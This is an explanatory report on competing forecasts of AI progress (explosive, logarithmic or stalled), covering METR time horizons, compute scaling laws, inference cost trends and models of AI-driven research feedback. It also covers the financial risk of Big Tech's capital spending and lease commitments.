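# Whether AI progress will be explosive, logarithmic or stalled, and the risk of concentrated investment in it

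## What is being forecast, and how much money depends on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do work for which people need to think, such as programming, translation or mathematical proof. The leading systems have improved so quickly since about 2019 that informed people now make sharply conflicting forecasts. Some expect AI to speed up its own development and overtake human experts in most fields within a few years. Others expect progress to continue at a steeply rising cost, or to stop. A small group of companies, with money from shareholders and lenders, is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and has to decide how many to build before anyone can tell which forecast is right. How capable AI becomes will not by itself determine whether those who paid for it get their money back.

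### Compute, capability and the time horizon

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference. Both use compute, the computing work that specialised chips do in data centres. Developers pay for training before they have a product to sell, whereas customers pay for inference. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that inference brought in "well over half" of the AI revenue of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

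Capability means what a system can do, and researchers judge it by tests or by the tasks the system completes. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace a new benchmark (it is then "saturated"), someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. A trend line over many years therefore needs some other unit.

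In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed human working time. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and looked for the length of task at which a model's success rate falls to one half. That length is the model's time horizon. To find it, METR fits a curve of the form

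p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* devotes most of a long list of questions to common misreadings of this number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; the model usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a competent newcomer without background in the project, so someone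 who already knew the code would need less time. The tasks are mostly self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can grade, and METR found that models do worse on messier work.

### What the models of December 2026 can do

The horizon has still risen steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is uncertain. METR's range was 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to set an upper limit.

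METR has since added longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described capabilities as rising fast and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper estimated about seven months. A 40-hour week is nearly fifty times the 50 minutes that Ziegler and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

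*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of where AI may go after it reaches human level, lists some remarkable individual results: a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs.

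Ordinary office work has proved harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, but none met the standard the group expects of an employee. According to internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The share doubled in seven months but is still far below what a horizon of a working week might suggest.

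### Three curves

On an explosive curve, AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, and each improvement brings the next one sooner, so the growth rate itself rises. On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain in capability requires developers to multiply compute by the same factor, so progress lasts as long as someone keeps paying for the extra compute. A stall is a lasting slowdown in capability gains, even if models keep getting cheaper.

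Genewein and colleagues frame the question in terms of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra chips. They estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. Capability would then rise in a straight line if each tenfold increase added the same amount, or exponentially if capability were proportional to effective compute. Feedback from AI research done by AI could speed up growth further, until some friction slowed it and produced an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows at what point that friction would set in.

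There is evidence for the feedback, but much of it is not public. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI models, but Anthropic redacted the most important data. The case for a stall rests more on possible obstacles. Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) lists a shortage of training data, compute or funding, and a hard limit in the design of the models. Carlini had no evidence that such a limit was near, and thought AI could either plateau for five years or reach human level within three.

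The shape of the curve also depends on the unit. A time horizon that doubles every few months grows exponentially when measured in hours of human work, but linearly when measured in doublings. Logarithmic returns would produce the same straight line if compute grew by a constant factor each year, so a rising time horizon is compatible with either explosive or logarithmic progress. A shrinking doubling time is better evidence of acceleration. The fall from 7 months to 3.6 is some evidence of this, though METR changed its task set during that period and spending on compute was also rising.

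Even so, Wall Street closely studies the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express.

### Who is paying, and how much

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them. Much of their compute comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that build and rent out the most computing capacity, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet also develops leading models itself, as does Meta, which builds on a similar scale. Chipmakers supply these companies, with Nvidia making processors and Samsung and SK Hynix making memory. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* shows how closely the chipmakers' share prices follow the hyperscalers' budgets. The shares slumped in July 2026 on fears of a slowdown and recovered within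 days when Amazon raised its forecast.

The money comes from the companies' own earnings, from lenders and from shareholders. The rating agency Moody's put the direct debt of six of the largest builders at roughly $460 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Many of the shareholders are invested in AI without having decided to be, because they are saving for a pension in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies in which a few technology firms weigh heavily.

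Capital spending, the money that goes into lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is the usual measure of the build-out. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists planned 2026 spending of $220 billion by Amazon, up to $205 billion by Alphabet, about $170 billion by Microsoft and up to $145 billion by Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), so their spending could rise by as much as 80% in one year. Quarterly figures from the Financial Times show a similar jump, from $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $207 billion a year later, as relayed in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (Finance.ua). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans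 to spend up to $88 billion more.

These totals include some spending on warehouses and offices, though Jassy said most of Amazon's share goes to AI. Of the five companies, only Microsoft took in more cash from operations in the third quarter than it spent on capital assets.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed an even larger sum, more than $3 trillion, to spending in later years, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is rent on leases that have not begun, some of them 30 years long. The other $1.9 trillion covers orders for equipment, energy and buildings, along with some items that have little to do with data centres, such as content licences.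 The count excludes existing leases and debt, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Adding it to the total for capital spending would count some of the money twice, because an order for servers is a commitment today and becomes capital spending when the servers arrive.

Leases are the hardest part to undo. A company generally records a signed lease as a liability only once the building is ready for use. Until then, it discloses the future rent in the notes to its accounts. In August 2026, Murugaboopathy's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* found that the same five companies had about $1.09 trillion of rent on leases that had not yet begun, compared with about $285 billion already on their balance sheets.

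### Two ways for AI to be a dud

Someone who predicts that AI will be a dud may mean that the technology will stop improving (a stall) or that it will earn too little to repay its investors, whether or not it keeps improving (a commercial disappointment). Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the boom as several bets at once: that the technology keeps improving, that demand for it keeps growing, and that society can supply the chips, power and data. Investors could lose money if any one of these bets fails, and only the first is directly about capability.

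On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy in technology shares, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall to worries about AI spending and cash flow, and to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. But three weeks later, METR reported that AI capability was still climbing exponentially.

In a larger historical case, American telecom companies spent billions in the late 1990s on infrastructure that took a decade to turn profitable, according to Hindustan Times' *The new maths*. The technology was useful throughout. That episode fills one cell of the grid below, and the other cells hold situations that AI could plausibly produce.

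| Path of capability | Investors repaid | Investors not repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive | Attackers have the newest model, so defenders against cyberattack must buy it too, and its few suppliers charge accordingly | Better algorithms make AI work so cheap that rival suppliers compete the profit away |
| Logarithmic | Businesses rent more and more inference from models that improve step by step, as Amazon's Jassy expects | The telecom pattern: a useful, improving technology whose early backers wait a decade for a profit |
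| Stalled | Developers stop paying for ever larger training runs and sell the models they have inside everyday products | Demand levels off while Oracle still owes many years of rent on data centres |

Falling prices explain the apparent paradox in the top right cell. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, a 4,096-fold drop. They expect the work today's models can do to become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers. Users would gain enormously, but a company that had bought its chips at the old prices might not. An explosion in capability would presumably make prices fall faster. However, Genewein and colleagues also say that the most advanced models may need much more compute, and that competing customers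 cannot settle for last year's version.

The same argument makes the bottom left cell somewhat plausible, because prices could keep falling and use could keep spreading after the best models stopped improving. Carlini expected a plateau to bring cheaper models in more products, without upheaval. Still, the cells are not equally likely. The companies are building for demand that keeps growing, and Jassy has said that Amazon will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. If progress stalled, much of that capacity would be half built or already under contract, so a commercial disappointment would be more likely, though not certain.

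Companies and investors also differ in when they are paid and how much they need. A chipmaker is paid soon after it delivers the chips. A lender needs only interest and principal, while a shareholder who bought at a high price needs profits larger than other buyers already expected. Oracle's commitments last the longest. It has signed $260 billion of leases that begin between its 2027 and 2029 financial years and mostly run for 15 to 19 years, so it will owe rent into the 2040s however AI progresses. It has warned that the leases may outlast its customers' contracts.

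## Logarithmic returns to computing power

Most measurements relevant to the shape of AI progress plot a model's performance against the compute that went into it. They usually show logarithmic or nearly logarithmic returns. Whether those returns justify the investment depends on how much each improvement is worth and how long developers can keep multiplying the compute.

### Formulas that look alike on a chart

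Returns to compute are logarithmic when

score = a + b · log₁₀(compute)

where a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. Going from 1 unit to 10 earns b points, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a test score cannot rise above 100%.

A power law is a different relation:

error = k · compute^(−α)

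Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining error. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models follow such a law over several orders of magnitude, whether they varied compute, training text or the number of parameters, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. They measured error by test loss, which captures how badly a model predicts the next word of text it has not seen.

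The exponent α for compute was 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as much compute. A tenfold increase reduces the loss by only about 11%. Starting from a loss of 6, the first tenfold increase takes off 0.65 and the sixth takes off 0.37, which leaves a loss of about 3. With an exponent this small, the power law and the logarithm give nearly the same curve when compute grows by a factor of ten or a hundred, and people often call both logarithmic.

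Neither formula includes time. Progress would be logarithmic in time if the gain between year 1 and year 10 equalled the gain between year 10 and year 100. Logarithmic returns produce that pattern only when compute grows by equal additions, say one more data centre every year. When compute instead multiplies by a constant factor g each year, log(g^t) = t · log(g), so the score rises linearly with time.

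Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on some test. The yearly gain is then 10 · log₁₀(g).

| How fast compute grows | Points gained a year | Time to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 7.8 | 3.9 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 4.0 | 7.5 years |
| Doubling every two years | 1.5 | 20 years |

Gaining the 30 points takes the same thousandfold increase in computing power in every row, and only the time needed differs. The top two rows are based on Epoch AI's estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The bottom row is close to Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Steady progress therefore needs computing power that keeps multiplying, and a developer that added the same amount each year would see its gains shrink.

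### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has argued in a series of essays that these returns are poor. One of the first, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), starts from the exponent of 0.05. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute a model needs rises as the 20th power of its accuracy. The corresponding powers are 11 for training text and 13 for parameters. Methods that computer scientists consider practical seldom involve powers above 3.

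OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. Each model was plainly better than the one before, but Ord points out that 70 times the resources should produce a visible improvement in any field. Progress has been impressive for the time it took but poor for the money spent. Ord thinks that early enthusiasts such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei liked the scaling laws because costs had so much room to rise. A large company could afford even a model that needed thousands of times more compute than any earlier one, and the model might be worth the price.

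Algorithms also improve. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while compute itself grew fourfold. Together, these would make effective compute grow twelvefold a year. But Ord does not think this overcomes the poor returns described by the scaling laws. If the compute a method needs rises explosively as results improve, it will still do so after being cut to a third.

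That applies better to a single improvement than to a steady stream of them. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three every year, a fixed amount of compute yields another 4.8 points each year in the ten-point example, since 10 · log₁₀(3) = 4.8. Fourfold annual growth in compute adds 6.0, for a total of 10.8. Somewhat under half of the progress would therefore continue if compute stopped growing, provided that researchers kept finding better algorithms at the same rate. They might not, because they need compute to test new ideas.

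Ord also allows for a larger surprise, the discovery of a more efficient way for AI to learn. Such ways must exist, because people learn without reading an entire internet of text. If someone found one, developers could immediately run it on the data centres they had built for less efficient methods.

### Straight lines and falling prices

Since late 2024 developers have increasingly improved results by letting a model work for longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, the first of its "reasoning models", writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI announced it with a chart in which accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rises in a straight line as compute increases. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by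 Ord, contrasts this with the usual chart of Moore's law, whose logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential progress look modest. OpenAI's chart instead understates the exponential growth in compute needed to keep improving accuracy.

Ord compared the o1 chart with results from a team that used brute force, running language models on the same problem up to thousands of times and keeping the best answer. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, the team's curves were also nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. They bent only near the ends, where a score approaches zero or its ceiling. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force but says the published chart is not enough to establish this. A steeper line or a higher ceiling would be good evidence. A line that had only moved to the left would be weaker evidence, because it would mean only that the same results take less computing power, by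 some fixed factor.

OpenAI's next model, o3, scored as high as 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, where o1 had scored 32%. But the best o3 result used over a thousand times as much compute as o1 in its cheapest setting, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years (4^5 = 1,024), and concluded that OpenAI had shown what would be affordable around 2030.

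Prices have probably fallen faster than that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, a rate that would close Ord's gap in under three years.

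Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts token prices for model quality and finds that they fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, about seven times the rate found by tracking each model's own price. The amount American businesses paid per million tokens fell by a similar proportion in six months, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported in Fortune (2026). Some of that drop probably reflects customers moving to cheaper models, since the share of use going to the most advanced ones also fell. The estimates differ mainly because they hold different things constant, and price per token can be misleading when newer models use more tokens on each task.

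The fastest estimates also rest on benchmarks, which overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate large ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that such models tend to be more brittle. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that developers had made much of their progress on hard benchmarks only by using more expensive models.

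Cheaper inference weakens Ord's claim that customers will go on paying these bills, but the returns remain logarithmic. A result that cost $50,000 may cost $5,000 a year later. In the ten-point example, the next 10 points will still cost ten times as much as the current score.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, and software rewards the attempts that succeed. RL improved results by teaching models to choose better reasoning steps and to benefit from taking more of them.

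In OpenAI's published data, the same gain in score takes a much smaller increase in inference compute than in reinforcement learning (RL) compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates the slopes from the o1 charts. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% through RL would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. At these slopes, a hundredfold increase in RL compute gives about the same gain as a tenfold increase in inference compute. A later chart for o3 fits the estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

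RL nevertheless looked cheap because developers had started with so little of it. Raising RL compute tenfold, from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, increases the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5, since (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 already used equal amounts in July 2025, and in October Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

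Ord then asked how much compute it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Earlier estimates suggest it would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which by Ord's ratio means about a million times as much RL compute. For a model like Grok 4, that much RL would use about five years of the world's electricity. The remaining option is to let models think for longer, which the developer pays for every time a customer asks a question, whereas it pays for training once.

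Epoch AI's reply accepts much of this but doubts the numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the horizontal axis, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope, which is the kind of progress Ord had asked for. In one comparison, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI does. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost. RL can also let a model do some tasks that it could not do before, however long it ran.

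Independent experiments show a less regular pattern than the straight lines both sides draw. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fits reinforcement learning better than a power law. Gains are slow at first, then fast, and then level off. A power law fitted to runs of 1,500 to 50,000 hours of chip time predicted a final score of 1.0, but the real curve levelled off near 0.65. Returns can look logarithmic in the middle of such a curve and then become much worse.

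The height of the plateau depends partly on whether RL teaches a model anything new. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then compared one model's answers to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the model's 16 earlier answers to the same question.

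Cheng and colleagues also measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 tries. In mathematics this share usually fell after RL, even though success on the first try rose. On a task called BoxNet, where the model seldom succeeded before RL, the share rose from 34% to 51%. They derived both a logarithmic and an S-shaped law for RL from a simple mathematical model, but only as approximations over a limited range. How well the fitted curves predicted later training varied with the data and the test.

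Ord's ratio is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models. METR's measurements of what models can do show no slowdown since the essay appeared, but they don't refute the ratio because they leave out what the models cost to run.

### What a point is worth

Percentages on a test are a poor guide to usefulness when a job has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out why. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the job. It then completes t steps with probability p^t, and the number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is

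H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 90% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. The last improvement, of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

To see whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a table assigning numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, and the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, but even the best of this group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models did worse when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, which violates the assumption that steps are independent. Letting the models reason before answering fixed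 this problem, but making them larger did not. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even 4 steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, did more than 100 and GPT-5 did more than 2,100.

The threshold effect is real, but it does not by itself overcome the scaling law. When p is close to 1, the formula reduces to H ≈ 0.69/(1 − p), so doubling the length of the job requires halving the error per step. If that error fell as slowly as the test loss, each doubling would take a million times as much compute. METR's time horizon has doubled more than five times since early 2025, and nobody has increased compute a millionfold in that time. Errors per step must therefore have fallen far faster than test loss, presumably because of RL, longer reasoning and models that catch their own mistakes. This makes the 20th power in *The Scaling Paradox* a weak guide to how much more useful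 work models can do with extra compute.

Changing the vertical scale can turn logarithmic returns into proportional ones. If score = a + b · log₁₀(compute), then 10^((score − a)/b) equals compute, so returns measured on that new scale are proportional to compute. Neither scale is mathematically more correct. Dollars are a natural unit for costs, but capability has no natural unit until someone specifies what it is for.

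In *Three Observations*, a short essay of February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

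The argument holds if its premise about value is true. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of intelligence, and that 10 more points multiply a model's value by v. If v is 20, ten times the compute yields twenty times the value, and each additional dollar returns more than the last. If v is 3, value still grows exponentially with intelligence, but the return on each additional dollar falls. At v = 10, the return is constant. Faster-than-exponential growth in value would eventually push v past 10, whatever its starting point. But Altman gave no measurement of this growth, and he runs a company that depends on investors accepting the claim.

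The financial return from longer tasks is also uncertain. If customers pay for AI roughly as they pay for human hours, a model that can do jobs twice as long is worth about twice as much per job, which would not cover a tenfold rise in cost. But a model that can finish a whole project without supervision may be worth far more than an hourly rate implies, because the customer no longer has to divide up the work and check the pieces. Ord grants that financial returns could scale much better than technical scores, and notes that this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

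### How long compute can keep multiplying

For now, training compute is growing exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate of 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds. In the ten-point example, these rates would add 7.0 and 6.1 points a year.

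Chip production is growing more slowly than that, at 2.5-fold a year. The leading developers have outpaced it by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers how long this can continue. OpenAI had an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, after which they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

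Their spending suggests they are still on that course. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Once the spare share is gone, the whole industry would have to grow fourfold a year to keep up the pace. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so budgets would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4/1.49). Total AI capital spending may be around $1 trillion in 2027, nearly 1% of world output. If it then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that fourfold growth could continue at that stage only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

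In August 2026, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to adding compute. But most of the largest builders already spend more than their operations bring in, so further growth depends more on lenders and shareholders.

Power and chips take time to supply. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow as projects became larger, because a site of more than one gigawatt usually takes several years to build and a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years. But since August 2024 the record for the most computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Demand has grown even faster, and the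 hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

Newer chips are easing some of the shortage of computing power because they are better suited to running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This helps developers serve customers and let models reason for longer, but it helps less with training.

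The forecasts differ mostly over what happens around the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study from September 2025, found that exponential growth in compute, investment, data and energy could probably continue until 2030. It said the most likely causes of a slowdown were investors changing their minds and a shortage of chips or energy. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that developers will run out of natural text at about the same time. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years.

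The ten-point example gives a similar slowdown. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, by 49% a year, compute would eventually contribute 1.7 points a year, down from 6.0 with fourfold growth. The fall would be gradual, because even a flat budget adds to the stock of chips for several years. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, capability would rise by 6.5 points a year, about 60% of the earlier 10.8. Better algorithms would account for nearly three quarters of that, so the pace would depend mainly on how quickly human researchers, or AI systems doing the same work, could find them.

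## Explosive growth through AI that improves AI

If AI systems can find better algorithms themselves, progress may no longer depend on how many people do AI research. The classic version of this idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

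Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out the unstated premise that the process has to repeat, with each system building a more capable successor. Repetition alone is not enough. If the first step added 1 unit of ability and each later step added half as much as the one before, the gains would continue forever but never total more than 2 units. For an explosion, better AI has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

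Researchers now often study the software intelligence explosion, which is a narrower case than Good's. In this case, AI progress keeps accelerating by itself even though the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay the same.

### The growth equation

A simple way to describe the feedback is

dA/dt = k · A^r

where A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k sets the scale. The exponent r measures how much better AI speeds up further improvement, since doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. If A = 1 at the start and k = 1, the solutions for three values of r are:

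| Returns | Formula for A | A at time 1 | A at time 1.5 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 4 |
| r = 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.39 |
| r = 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

With r = 0.5, growth is quadratic and each doubling of A takes about 41% longer than the last. With r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. Mathematicians call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity.

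Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation could still describe AI well over a large range of capabilities before progress reached some limit. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption.

### Why ideas get harder to find

The value of r depends on two obstacles, which the economist Charles Jones built into a model of economic growth in 1995:

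dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster, because some of them do the same work. The exponent β is above zero and reflects how ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of technology halves every time the technology improves fourfold. In Jones's account, technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially too.

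AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with C · A, where C is the fixed amount of compute, turns the Jones equation into the simple one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth then explodes if λ is greater than β. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous without necessarily becoming more intelligent. The equation may underestimate growth, because these researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

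According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, economists usually test this condition by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the returns to research look strong enough for an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that algorithms probably have improved faster. But laboratories added staff gradually during the years studied. Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion, because a sudden increase in AI researchers might cause more duplication and some research has to happen in sequence.

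AI could accelerate its own progress through hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software feedback loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for one in which AI expands chip production.

### How long each round takes

In the simple equation, A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Ord shows that this follows from modelling growth as a power of A. If dA/dt = A · log(A) instead, A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. This equation could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew.

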